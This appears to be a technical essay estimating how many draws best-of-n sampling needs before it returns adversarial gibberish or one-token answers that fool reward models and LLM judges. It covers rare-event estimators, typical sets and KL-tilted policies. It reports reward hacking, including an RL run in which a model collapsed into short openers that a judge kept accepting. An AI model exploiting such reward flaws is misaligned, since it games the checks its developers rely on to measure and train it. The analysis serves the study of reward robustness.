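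### Random tokens cost at least ln V nats on average

One bound holds for every model, including a badly trained one. Pick a token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of V, whatever the text before it. Its average surprisal is

(1/V) × Σᵢ ln(1/pᵢ),

which is the negative logarithm of the geometric mean of the V probabilities. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, and the ordinary mean is 1/V because the probabilities add up to 1. The average surprisal is therefore at least ln V, and it equals ln V only if the model gives every token the same probability. Since this applies at each position, L random tokens cost at least L ln V nats on average.

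Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary size V of about 128,000 tokens, so ln V is 11.8 nats and the negative log-probability of twenty random tokens averages at least 235 nats. Larger vocabularies change this very little. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) lists 250,880 tokens for BLOOM-1.7B and 262,208 for Gemma 3 4B, which gives 12.4 and 12.5 nats per token.

A useful model typically gives a random token less probability than a uniform distribution would, because it concentrates its probability on sensible tokens. Suppose the nonsensical tokens have total probability m, spread evenly, and the vocabulary has V tokens. A random token then has a negative log probability of about ln(V/m), which is 18.7 nats for m = 10⁻³ and V = 128,000.

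The bound concerns an average, so a search could in principle find gibberish with an unusually high probability, but a counting argument limits how much of it there can be. At most 8 billion strings can each have a probability of one in 8 billion or more, since otherwise their probabilities would add up to more than 1. There are about 10¹⁰² strings of twenty tokens. To match the fluent answers at the end of the previous section, a gibberish string would have to be one of those 8 billion at most. That limit also includes the short answers the model is likely to give, which leaves room for fewer gibberish strings.

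### One string against the whole set

Best-of-n depends on the total probability of all the adversarial strings, which can be enormously larger than the probability of any one of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that at every position a model spreads a total probability of 10⁻³ for nonsense evenly across a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Each nonsense token then has a probability of 7.8 × 10⁻⁹. A given string of twenty has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶² (a negative log-probability of 373 nats), so best-of-n would need around 10¹⁶² draws to find it.

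The sampler produces some string of twenty nonsense tokens when it picks nonsense twenty times in a row, which has a probability of (10⁻³)²⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁰. On the Qwen reward model, 1% of random strings beat GPT-5's answer. If the same share of these nonsense strings have an adversarial reward, the adversarial ones have a total probability of 10⁻⁶², or 143 nats, so n must be near 10⁶² to sample one.

In general, for strings of L tokens of which a fraction f are adversarial, the costs are:

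- one given string: L × ln(V/m)
- the whole adversarial set: L × ln(1/m) + ln(1/f).

The vocabulary size cancels out of the second formula because a larger vocabulary makes each string rarer but increases the number of strings by the same factor. The fraction f matters little because it enters only once, while the junk mass enters at every token. If one string in a billion were adversarial instead of one in a hundred, the total would rise from 143 to 159 nats. If f stayed at one in a hundred but the junk mass were 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻³, the total would rise to 189 nats.

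| Junk mass | One given string (nats) | Draws needed | Set holding 1% of strings (nats) | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 267 | 10¹¹⁶ | 37 | 10¹⁶ |
| 1% | 327 | 10¹⁴² | 97 | 10⁴² |
| 0.1% | 373 | 10¹⁶² | 143 | 10⁶² |
| 0.01% | 419 | 10¹⁸² | 189 | 10⁸² |

The top row uses the most smoothing that Hewitt and colleagues' example allows. A model with that much junk mass would put nonsense in one token out of five, making its ordinary answers unreadable. With a junk mass of 0.1%, about 39% of 500-token answers would contain at least one stray token, so the output could resemble that of a mediocre model sampled without filtering. For a billion draws to reach the adversarial set, the junk mass would have to be about 45% at every position.

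Even 10⁻⁶² is far too small for gibberish to win often. On the previous section's made-up reward curve, gibberish needed 7 × 10⁻¹² to compete with fluent answers, which is more than 50 orders of magnitude higher. The 1% is probably generous too, for the reasons given in that section.

These figures can rise or fall if the base model spreads its probability for nonsense unevenly across tokens. If each token of an adversarial string had ten times its even share, the string's negative log probability would fall by 46 nats to 327, which still makes it far too unlikely to sample. The figure for the whole set would be below 143 nats if the nonsense that the base model makes more probable also tends to earn high rewards, and above 143 if it tends to earn low ones.

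The twenty tokens also don't have to be consecutive. Suppose a reward model gives an undeserved bonus to any 500-token answer with twenty nonsense tokens somewhere in it. There are about 10³⁵ ways to choose the positions, and the probability of exactly twenty nonsense tokens is about 10⁻²⁵, or 57 nats. If only 1% of those answers earn the bonus, the figure rises to 62 nats, which is still far less than 143. Such an answer is still 96% readable, and it would take about 10²⁷ draws to find one.

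The calculation assumes that the junk mass stays the same throughout, and this assumption could affect the result more than any other. Hewitt and colleagues show why it might not hold, using a 5-gram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the four before it. Once a smoothed version of this model picks a word that doesn't fit, the resulting context is one that never appeared in its training data, so it can only draw more words from the smoothing distribution. If nonsense also makes further nonsense likelier in a modern model, the probability of twenty nonsense tokens could be much higher than the probability of the first raised to the twentieth power.

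For comparison, the 1,340 nats that Kwa and colleagues measured for their best string against Starling correspond to around 10⁵⁸² draws. This figure is for one string, and it sets no upper limit on the combined probability of all the others with similar rewards.

### Measuring a string and estimating a set

Computing a string's probability doesn't require sampling it. A single forward pass (one run of the network) over the prompt and the string gives the model's next-token distribution at every position. Adding up the surprisals (negative log probabilities) of the string's twenty tokens gives its total surprisal, and hence its probability. This works as easily for a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ as for one of 10⁻², so anyone with an optimized string and access to the base model's probabilities can calculate how many draws best-of-n would need to find it.

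The same method gives a lower bound on the probability of the whole adversarial set, because the set is at least as likely as all its known members together. The bound is usually very weak. In the example, the set's log-probability is 231 nats higher than a single string's, but counting 800 equally likely strings instead of one raises the bound by only 6.7 nats. A search can't close that gap by listing strings, because the set contains about 10¹⁰⁰ of them.

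Importance sampling can do better than drawing strings from the base model. It draws them from another distribution, q, that produces the target strings often. A draw x counts as p(x)/q(x) if it hits the target, where p(x) is its probability under the base model, and as zero if it misses. The average over all draws estimates the target's total probability under the base model.

In the example, q could pick all twenty tokens uniformly at random. Under the even-spread assumption, almost any such string is (10⁻³)²⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁰ times as likely under the base model as under q. About 100 of 10,000 draws would be adversarial, so the estimate would be (100/10,000) × 10⁻⁶⁰ = 10⁻⁶², with a relative standard error of about 10%. Ten thousand draws would be enough to estimate a probability that direct sampling couldn't detect in the lifetime of the universe.

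Base models don't spread probability evenly across nonsense strings, which can make the method fail. Suppose that one adversarial string in a million is 10¹² times more likely than the others. These few strings then hold nearly all the probability of the set, but a run with 100 adversarial hits would almost certainly include none of them. The estimate would be about a million times too low, even though its apparent error would be small. Importance sampling is correct on average over many repetitions, but if q rarely samples the strings that hold most of the probability, most individual runs give an underestimate.

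### How accurate rare-event estimators are so far

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested importance sampling and some alternatives on events with known probabilities. Their models always returned the token with the highest logit, so the randomness came from the inputs. The task was to estimate how often a random input would make the model return a given token.

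The study used three small transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The inputs came from eight simple recipes, such as random hexadecimal characters or English words in random order, with each token drawn independently. To find the true probabilities of output tokens, the study ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs. It then selected up to 256 target tokens per model and recipe with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each estimator a budget of about 65,000 model runs. With so few runs, direct sampling would usually miss the target.

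Two of the four estimators use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) calculates how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit, then samples the helpful tokens more often, treating each position separately. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favoring inputs with a high target logit, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the logit together.

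The other two methods don't need to find an input that produces the target. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the model's hidden state for 65,000 random inputs and splits each one into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if they were independent, and counts how many of the resulting 4.3 billion artificial hidden states would produce the target. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and estimates the probability from the curve's tail.

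The paper reports errors as squared differences between the logarithms of the true and estimated probabilities. Taking the square root and converting back gives the typical factor by which each estimator was wrong:

| Estimator | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| GLD | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| ITGIS | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
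| MHIS | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did best on every model, but only modestly better than guessing the same number each time. Results also varied a lot between recipes. On the four-layer model, MHIS was typically wrong by a factor of 2.7 on inputs from one recipe and by a factor of 10.5 on inputs from another. Either error would be too small to matter for estimating how large n must be, since a factor of 10 is only 2.3 nats out of 143. The experiment can't show whether the errors stay this small for probabilities 50 orders of magnitude lower, where no one can check the answer by brute force.

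The figures also make the estimators look more accurate than they are, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each estimator's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. They did this partly because the estimators often returned exactly zero, which would otherwise have counted as an infinite error. Someone estimating the probability of gibberish couldn't make this adjustment, because they wouldn't have the true probabilities.

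Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test without that adjustment. The importance-sampling estimates often fell to zero for the rarest tokens because the searches found no inputs that produced them. QLD avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest events. It combines parts of hidden states as if they were independent, which makes extreme results look too common. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public QLD code, which improved its results over those in the original paper.

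Their own method adapts multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. It starts with 2,000 hidden states and scores each by how close the target token is to having the highest logit. It keeps roughly the best 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves the copies at random without letting any score fall below the current threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats. If it keeps 40% each round, an event of probability 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4²³ is roughly 10⁻⁹.

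The best method depended on how Parulekar and Liu penalized errors. When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD did best because it tends to overestimate. Without calibration, errors were much more scattered, with a standard deviation across tokens of 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten depending on the case, or a factor of about 4 to more than 1,000. Even the smallest reference values were noisy, because an event of probability 10⁻⁹ is expected only about four times in 2³² samples, which gives a relative error of about 48%.

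### From rare inputs to rare answers

Both papers estimate rare events over inputs, while best-of-n concerns rare answers to a fixed prompt. The problems have the same form if the reward model replaces the language model in the experiments. The reward model's input is then an answer sampled from the base model, and the rare event is a reward above some threshold. Wu and Hilton's definition allows any input distribution, and they suggest an extension to inputs produced by a generative model. Their experiments don't cover this case because they used only inputs with independent tokens, whereas the tokens of a sampled answer depend heavily on each other.

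The estimators would also have to go much further into the tail. QLD turns N recorded hidden states into N² combinations, so at best it reaches probabilities of about 1/N². For a probability of 10⁻⁶², it would need around 10³¹ recordings. Multilevel splitting scales far better, because the number of rounds grows with the negative log of the probability. If 40% of samples survive each round, reaching 10⁻⁶² takes about 156 rounds. Small errors accumulate over that many rounds, but if each round's estimate were 5% too low, the final estimate would be only about 3,000 times too low, which is an error of 8 nats in a log probability of −143.

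Splitting on hidden states can reach states that no sequence of tokens produces, and it then assigns probability to something the sampler can never generate. This drawback matters more for gibberish than for the original task. Splitting on the answers themselves would avoid it, but that requires a way to make small random changes to a text that are consistent with the base model's probabilities. Parulekar and Liu cite work by Dorman and colleagues (2026) that samples whole completions by random walks of this general kind, but the method has to generate full sequences repeatedly.

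The closest match to best-of-n is a method by Angell and colleagues (2026) that estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed query. It alters the model's internal activations so that harmful answers become common, samples from the altered model, and weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A similar estimate for adversarial strings would need an altered model that often writes high-reward gibberish. Computing each of the two probabilities would then take one forward pass.

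Some rare events are easier to estimate by reasoning than by search. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input with a given hash is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero, but treating the hash as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or 177 nats. The calculation with 0.1% junk mass is also an estimate by reasoning. It assumes that a base model's nonsense is unrelated to what the reward model scores highly, and a search that found no counterexamples would not confirm that assumption.

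## Long outputs and the typical-set argument

Zhang and colleagues' gibberish ran to 2,048 tokens, about a hundred times the length of the strings in the previous section's calculation. Random variation averages out over that many tokens. If one token in a thousand is junk, an occasional 20-token answer will be 10% junk, but a 2,048-token answer practically never will. Long samples therefore almost always belong to a "typical set" of strings whose overall statistics are close to average. Gibberish lies outside that set, so, according to the typical-set argument against best-of-n, sampling won't return it.

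### Equipartition for coin flips

If a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, heads has a surprisal of 0.105 nats and tails has 2.303. The coin's entropy is its average surprisal per flip, which is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats.

Most runs of 1,000 flips contain about 100 tails, and 99.7% contain between 72 and 128. A run with exactly 100 tails has a surprisal of 325 nats, and every other run in that range is within 62 nats of that. As runs get longer, the surprisal per flip of a randomly drawn run converges to the entropy. This result, the asymptotic equipartition property, follows from the law of large numbers because a run's surprisal is a sum of independent terms, one for each flip. The typical set consists of the runs whose surprisal per flip is close to the entropy.

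The typical set, which consists of the runs with 72 to 128 tails, holds nearly all the probability but only about one in 10¹³⁶ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible runs. A run copied from a fair coin, with about 500 tails, is far outside the set and has a surprisal of about 1,204 nats.

The single likeliest run, 1,000 heads in a row, is also outside the typical set. Its surprisal is only 105 nats, which makes it about 10⁹⁵ times likelier than any particular run with 100 tails. But it is only one run, and 6 × 10¹³⁹ runs have exactly 100 tails. All heads would be expected about once in 6 × 10⁴⁵ runs of 1,000 flips.

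### Equipartition for language models

Unlike coin flips, tokens depend on the text before them. Mudumbai and Bell (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, propose a form of equipartition that allows for this dependence. A string's empirical entropy is the average, over its positions, of the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. Mudumbai and Bell argue that, for long sampled strings, the surprisal per token converges to this empirical entropy.

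The proof compares each token's surprisal with the entropy of the distribution it was sampled from. Entropy is average surprisal, so the difference is zero on average whatever the preceding text was. The differences at separate positions are therefore uncorrelated, even though the tokens themselves are not, and their variances add. If each variance is at most G², the average of L differences has a variance of at most G²/L, which shrinks to zero as L grows.

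This proof requires an upper limit on surprisals, which Gemma 2's logit cap sets at about 72.5 nats. A finite vocabulary would be enough without the cap, because very improbable tokens have large surprisals but occur too rarely to add much variance. With 128,000 tokens, the variance at any position is at most (ln 128,000)², or about 138. Even at that maximum, a 2,048-token sample has less than a 7% chance that its surprisal per token differs from its empirical entropy by more than 1 nat.

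In a revised version of the paper, Mudumbai and Bell report a few hundred test runs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, with outputs of up to 10,240 tokens. In the examples they plot, the surprisal per token consistently stayed within two standard deviations of the empirical entropy. The sampler chose only from the 100 most likely tokens at each step, which excludes almost all nonsense tokens, so the tests support the theorem for ordinary output but don't cover the far tail.

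Typical strings can still be bad. Some of the longest Llama outputs were repetitive or ungrammatical, but they still matched the theorem because the comparison uses the entropies along each string's own path. Suppose that after some junk text, a model assigns about equal probability to all 128,000 tokens at each position. The entropy at each position is then about 11.8 nats, and a continuation of random tokens also has a surprisal of about 11.8 nats per token. That continuation is typical by Mudumbai and Bell's measure, even if the model almost never produces the junk text that precedes it. Concluding that gibberish is atypical requires a source more like the coin, with nearly the same entropy per token for all its long outputs.

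The typical set also leaves out most good writing. Mudumbai and Bell assume that a model's entropy per token is lower, by some fixed gap, than it would be if the model chose uniformly among all grammatical strings. If the gap is only 0.07 nats, at most about one in 10⁶² of the grammatical strings of 2,048 tokens are typical. In the tests, an article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text by ChatGPT o1 Pro both had surprisals several standard deviations above Llama's empirical entropy for them.

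Other strings are atypical because they are too probable. Mudumbai and Bell illustrate this with a two-token model that repeats its previous token with probability 0.9, so the arithmetic is the same as for the coin. Its most likely output, one token repeated forever, is atypical. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern with excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*, which it had evidently memorized. They estimate that the model gave each correct token in the *Alice* excerpt a probability of about 99%. They conclude that Llama would almost never reproduce the excerpt verbatim, because a sample would diverge from it after about 100 tokens.

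A single long sample will very likely fall in the typical set, but a string outside that set can still be quite easy to reach with best-of-n, because the number of draws needed depends on the string's probability. For example, a string of 1,000 tokens with 99% probability each has a total surprisal of only 10 nats. If a reward model scored that exact text highest, best-of-n would need about 23,000 draws to find it.

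### What an atypical output costs

If tokens are independent, the probability of leaving the typical set is easy to calculate. Suppose each token is junk with probability m = 0.001, the middle value for junk mass in the previous section, and consider outputs of length L in which 90% of the tokens are junk.

Any one arrangement of junk and sensible tokens in these proportions has probability 0.001^(0.9L) × 0.999^(0.1L). This corresponds to a surprisal of 6.217 nats per token. But the junk can occupy many different positions, and the number of arrangements is about e^(0.325L). (The exponent is the entropy of the 0.9 coin.) Subtracting 0.325 from 6.217 leaves a cost of 5.892 nats per token. For a junk share of a, the general formula is

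D(a‖m) = a ln(a/m) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − m)).

This is the KL divergence of a coin with probability a from a coin with probability m. By the Chernoff bound, the probability that the junk share is at least a is at most e^(−L × D). Best-of-n therefore needs at least about e^(L × D) draws to find such an output.

| Junk share | Cost per token (nats) | Draws for 20 tokens | Draws for 2,048 tokens |
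|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | 10³ | 10³²⁶ |
| 50% | 2.76 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴⁵⁶ |
| 90% | 5.89 | 10⁵¹ | 10⁵²⁴⁰ |
| 100% | 6.91 | 10⁶⁰ | 10⁶¹⁴⁴ |

The formula slightly understates the number of draws. Direct calculation for 20 tokens at 90% junk gives 5 × 10⁵¹ draws. For the previous section's 500-token answer with 20 nonsense tokens, the formula gives 55 nats instead of 57. These errors are tiny compared with the effect of length, since doubling the length squares the number of draws.

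A 2,048-token answer contains two junk tokens on average. If n were ten trillion, which is large but imaginable, the formula implies that the answer with the most junk would probably contain about 20 junk tokens. Even if the reward model scored junk above everything else, best-of-n would therefore return an answer that was 99% readable.

As before, best-of-n needs more draws if only some of the junk strings score highly. It could need far fewer if junk makes further junk more likely, which the next section discusses.

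*Sanov's theorem* generalizes this calculation from the split between junk and sensible tokens to the share of every token in the vocabulary. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) use it in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* to study the rewards of long outputs. For m independent tokens (from here on, m is the length of the output), the probability of getting a particular unusual mix of tokens falls roughly as e^(−m × D), where D is the KL divergence of that mix from the base model's token probabilities. If many different mixes would count as a success, the one with the smallest divergence determines how fast the probability of success falls as m grows.

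The typical-set argument proves that producing an atypical output takes exponentially many draws, but that number is still finite. The argument does not establish what happens when a sampler can make that many draws.

### What exponentially many draws achieve

Yang and colleagues answer that question by comparing best-of-n with an ideal form of reinforcement learning. The ideal policy has the highest average reward of all policies whose KL divergence from the base model is at most some limit. It is a tilted distribution, which gives an output y the probability

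p(y) × exp(α r(y)) / Z.

Here p(y) is the probability under the base model, r(y) is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number α sets the strength of the tilt. At α = 0 the policy is the base model, and as α grows, the policy concentrates on the outputs with the highest rewards.

Suppose a badly flawed reward model gives one point for every junk token and nothing for other tokens. Tilting multiplies the odds of junk at each position by e^α. The base model's odds of junk are 1 to 999, so reaching 90% junk requires e^α = 8,991, or α = 9.1. The tilted policy's KL divergence from the base model is then 5.89 nats per token, the same value as in the table.

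This match is no coincidence. Yang and colleagues prove that if best-of-n takes

n = exp(mδ)

draws of m tokens each, it comes to resemble the tilted distribution with a KL limit of δ per token. In the junk example, setting δ to 5.89 makes best-of-n write about 90% junk in long outputs, and setting it to 0.37 makes it write about 10%.

The result follows from Sanov's theorem. With exp(mδ) draws, the sample will contain practically every mix of tokens whose divergence from the base model is below δ, and practically none whose divergence is above it. Best-of-n then picks the mix with the highest reward, which is the same mix the tilted distribution gives, because that distribution also maximizes reward within a KL limit. With enough draws, best-of-n can therefore go as far into the tail as an optimizer with the same KL limit.

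The two methods agree only per token, because the KL divergence between them tends to zero when divided by m, but the total can keep growing as long as it grows more slowly than m. Selection also makes the tokens of an output depend on each other. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, best-of-2 chooses between two-token outputs, and the top-scoring token appears in each position 33% of the time. It fills both positions 7.8% of the time, compared with 11.2% if the positions were independent.

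For short outputs and small n, best-of-n can match the optimal policy only roughly. Yang and colleagues plot an example with three possible tokens, outputs of ten tokens and n = 3, and describe the result as "remarkably close" to the optimum. The optimal policy raises the share of the top-scoring token from 20% to about 39%, but a normal approximation suggests that best-of-3 raises it to only about 29%. This is because the comparison gives the optimal policy a KL budget of ln 3, or 1.1 nats, while the standard formula gives best-of-3 a KL of only 0.43 nats. The difference of two-thirds of a nat is most of the budget here, but would be negligible if the budget were 100 nats.

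Results vary in other small cases. With randomly chosen probabilities and rewards for more than 1,000 possible outputs, Yang and colleagues found a KL divergence of at most 0.01 nats between the two methods for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible outputs, the divergence stayed below 0.5 nats. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* includes an example with three possible outputs in which best-of-n falls clearly short of the optimal trade-off until n is about 50. The best output has a probability of 0.05, so 50 draws include it 92% of the time.

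### Extending the result to text with memory

Yang and colleagues assume that every token is an independent draw from the same distribution, which is false of language models. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) relax this assumption in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* by letting the base model be a Markov chain, in which each token's probability depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens. They prove that with n = exp(mδ), the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilted distribution still tends to zero.

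In this setting, how improbable an unusual output is depends on its transitions between states of the chain. The measure is the average KL divergence of the transitions that actually follow each state in the output from those the base model would make, weighted by how often each state occurs. A token that is rare in general can therefore add little to this average in a context that makes it likely.

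A language model with a limited context window is a Markov chain if each state is the full contents of the window. However, the proof assumes that the chain can eventually get from any state to any other, and that the output is long enough for transition frequencies to settle down. Most answers end before they fill a modern context window, so no state comes up twice. The theorem shows that independence isn't essential to the exponential equivalence, but it doesn't establish how good the approximation is for a 2,048-token answer. Balasundaram and Rameshwar leave weaker conditions on the chain's memory to future work.

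If outputs are treated as a continuum, best-of-n and the tilted distribution can match exactly for a single output. Best-of-n weights an output by nuⁿ⁻¹, where u is its rank by reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The tilted distribution weights it by a multiple of exp(αr), where r is its reward. These weights are equal only if the reward is a constant plus (n − 1)/α times ln u. Rewards then have a maximum, and the probability of scoring below any given level falls exponentially as that level drops. In a discrete version with d equally likely words, the KL divergence between the two distributions is about n/(8(n − 2)d²), which is 0.000016 for n = 10 and d = 100.

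### Why real reward models break the equivalence

Both theorems require the reward to be additive. In Yang and colleagues' version, each token contributes a fixed number of points, whatever surrounds it, and the output's reward is the total. In Balasundaram and Rameshwar's version, each pair of adjacent states contributes a fixed number. Either way, a short passage can add only a limited amount, so a very high reward has to build up over the whole output.

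A reward model scores an entire answer at once, and that score need not be additive across tokens. Negating a sentence can reverse the value of everything after it. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish is a more extreme case, because in setting A most of the reward came in the last eighth of the string. If similar tokens had contributed similar amounts, that part would have added only about an eighth of the total.

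Without additivity, best-of-n and the ideal policy can differ greatly at the same KL limit. Suppose one string has a surprisal of 1,340 nats, like the best string Kwa and colleagues found against Starling, and a reward so high that it outweighs everything else. With a KL limit of 30 nats, a policy could return this string about 2% of the time and otherwise behave like the base model. Best-of-n with e³⁰ draws, about ten trillion, would return it with probability at most e^(30 − 1,340), or about 10⁻⁵⁶⁹.

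The tilted distribution depends on the size of the reward, so a high enough reward can offset any surprisal, whereas best-of-n uses only the ranking. This difference doesn't appear with additive rewards, because both methods then face the same trade-off at every token. It can appear with real reward models, and in those cases best-of-n is much more restricted than the theorems suggest.

### Selecting whole outputs or single tokens

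*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* uses an additive reward to show why long outputs are so hard for best-of-n. The paper acknowledges that a real language model's tokens aren't independent and that its reward will almost certainly not be additive. Each token earns between 0 and 1, and an output's reward is the average over its m tokens. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a sample beats the expected reward by ε or more is at most

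exp(−2mε²).

Best-of-n must therefore take at least about exp(2mε²) draws to gain ε. A gain of 0.1 requires at least about 22,000 draws for outputs of 500 tokens and 6 × 10¹⁷ for outputs of 2,048. The true number can be much larger. For the 90% junk example, Hoeffding's inequality gives only 1.6 nats per token, compared with the 5.89 calculated above, because the bound does not depend on how rare junk is.

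The paper compares this with selecting one token at a time. At each position, the sampler draws n candidate tokens and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose again that junk tokens earn 1 and others earn 0. The probability that at least one of n candidates is junk is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 90% at n = 2,302. This value of n doesn't depend on the length of the output.

| Output that is 90% junk | Selecting whole outputs | Selecting token by token |
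|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 10⁵¹ outputs | 46,000 tokens |
| 2,048 tokens | 10⁵²⁴⁰ outputs | 4.7 million tokens |

Selecting among whole outputs works only if all the rare tokens appear in the same draw. Token-by-token selection keeps each rare token as soon as it appears and draws the next one from there. Ordinary best-of-n can raise a string's probability by at most a factor of n. With n candidates at each position, selection can raise each token's probability in its context by up to a factor of n, so it can raise the probability of a string of L tokens by up to a factor of nᴸ. For 20 tokens and n = 2,302, that is a factor of about 10⁶⁷.

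The gap remains when the goal is to match a particular tilted distribution instead of the highest reward. Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/λ). A small λ makes it behave like ordinary best-of-n, and a large λ makes it behave like the base model. For a fixed λ, its output converges to the tilted distribution with α = 1/λ as n grows. The paper proves that the KL divergence between them is at most

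ln(1 + C/n),

where C is the variance of exp(r/λ) under the base model divided by the square of its mean.

For independent tokens with additive rewards, 1 + C multiplies from token to token, so C grows exponentially with length. With λ = 0.5 for each token and the worst case for rewards between 0 and 1, C is 1.38 for a single token. Then 277 draws per token, or 5,540 token draws in total, are enough to keep the total KL divergence of a 20-token output below 0.1 nats. Getting the same guarantee by sampling whole outputs requires about 340 million draws of 20 tokens each.

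Token-by-token selection is efficient, but it needs a reward for every candidate token. If each score requires a separate run of a large reward model, the 4.7 million evaluations in the junk example could take too much compute to be practical, although repeated tokens would need only one evaluation each. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* suggests process reward models as a practical compromise. These models score each step of a chain of reasoning, so a sampler can select one step at a time.

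Scores for unfinished text must also indicate which continuations will earn a high final reward. An additive reward guarantees this, because a point earned early still counts at the end. The strings in Zhang and colleagues' setting A earned most of their reward so late that choosing each token by the reward so far would have done little to favor the tokens that led to them.

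## Single symbols, repetition loops and junk text that base models produce readily

The figure of 10⁶¹⁴⁴ draws for 2,048 junk tokens assumes that each junk token is as improbable as the first. Some kinds of nonsense are far more probable than that. A one-symbol answer has very few token probabilities to multiply. A model that has started to repeat itself tends to continue, and after a few garbled words, more garble may become likely. If nonsense like this earned a high enough reward, best-of-n might find it within thousands of draws, in some cases regardless of the string's length.

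### Answers of one or two tokens

Developers often use a language model as a judge, giving it a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asking it to output yes or no on whether the candidate is right. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a range of judges candidates with no answer in them, such as a lone punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. Averaged over ten such candidates and five sets of reasoning questions, the acceptance rate was 67% for Qwen2.5-72B and 81% for LLaMA3-70B, both open models, and 15% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

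Zhao and colleagues came across the problem when a reinforcement learning run collapsed and the model being trained began to answer with short openers that the judge kept accepting. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model samples, so ordinary sampling must have produced such openers at some point in the run, though training may already have made them more likely by then.

The least probable token in a short answer may well be the end marker. For illustration, a model might begin one answer in ten with a stock opener but stop right after it once in 100,000 times, so the opener alone would have a probability of 10⁻⁶ as a complete answer. A lone symbol might have a probability of 0.01 as the first token and be followed by the end marker one time in 100, which gives 10⁻⁴.

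Best-of-n needs about 10,000 draws (9.2 nats) to find a string of probability 10⁻⁴ and about a million (13.8 nats) to find one of probability 10⁻⁶. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used at most 2,048 draws, which would produce the first string about 19% of the time and the second 0.2% of the time. The other kinds of nonsense considered so far are all far less probable.

A yes-or-no judge produces many ties, which limits how often such a string wins. Suppose best-of-n picks at random among the accepted answers. If the string has probability p and all other accepted answers have total probability q, it returns the string with probability at most p/(p + q). On a question that the base model gets right half the time, a string of probability 10⁻⁵ wins at most once in 50,000 runs. On a question where q is only 10⁻⁷, the same string wins 99% of the time once n is well above 100,000. But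 q also includes fluent wrong answers that the judge accepts by mistake, so such questions may be rare even among hard ones.

A reward model with a continuous score produces few ties, so a one-symbol answer would have to outscore the best fluent answer in the sample to win. A judge accepting the one-symbol answer is little evidence that it could do so.

### Why a long loop costs little more than a short one

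Language models sometimes repeat a phrase or list item until they reach the length limit. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, credit Holtzman and colleagues with bringing wide attention to the problem in 2020. Holtzman and colleagues showed that models wrote generic, repetitive text when the decoding method favored the most likely tokens or strings. Such text can be atypical because it is too probable, like 1,000 heads in a row from the biased coin.

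As long as a model stays in a loop, the loop fixes its entire context. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, use this to write the probability that the loop survives m more repeats as a product,

Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Qₘ,

where Qⱼ is the probability of completing copy j without deviating. The cost in nats is the sum of the terms ln(1/Qⱼ). How it grows depends on how quickly the chance of leaving the loop, 1 − Qⱼ, shrinks from one repeat to the next.

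| Chance of leaving at repeat j | Cost of 100 repeats (nats) | Cost of 1,000 repeats (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| always 1% | 1.0 | 10.1 |
| 1/(j + 1) | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| halves each time, starting at 50% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Chen and Wang prove that, under plain sampling, a loop has a positive chance of never ending if and only if the chances of leaving at each token add up to a finite number, as they do in the last row. No model with bounded logits can meet this condition. Gemma 2's logit cap, for example, leaves a chance of at least 2 × 10⁻²¹ of escaping at every token. But at that rate, staying in the loop would not noticeably lower the probability of any output that fits in a context window.

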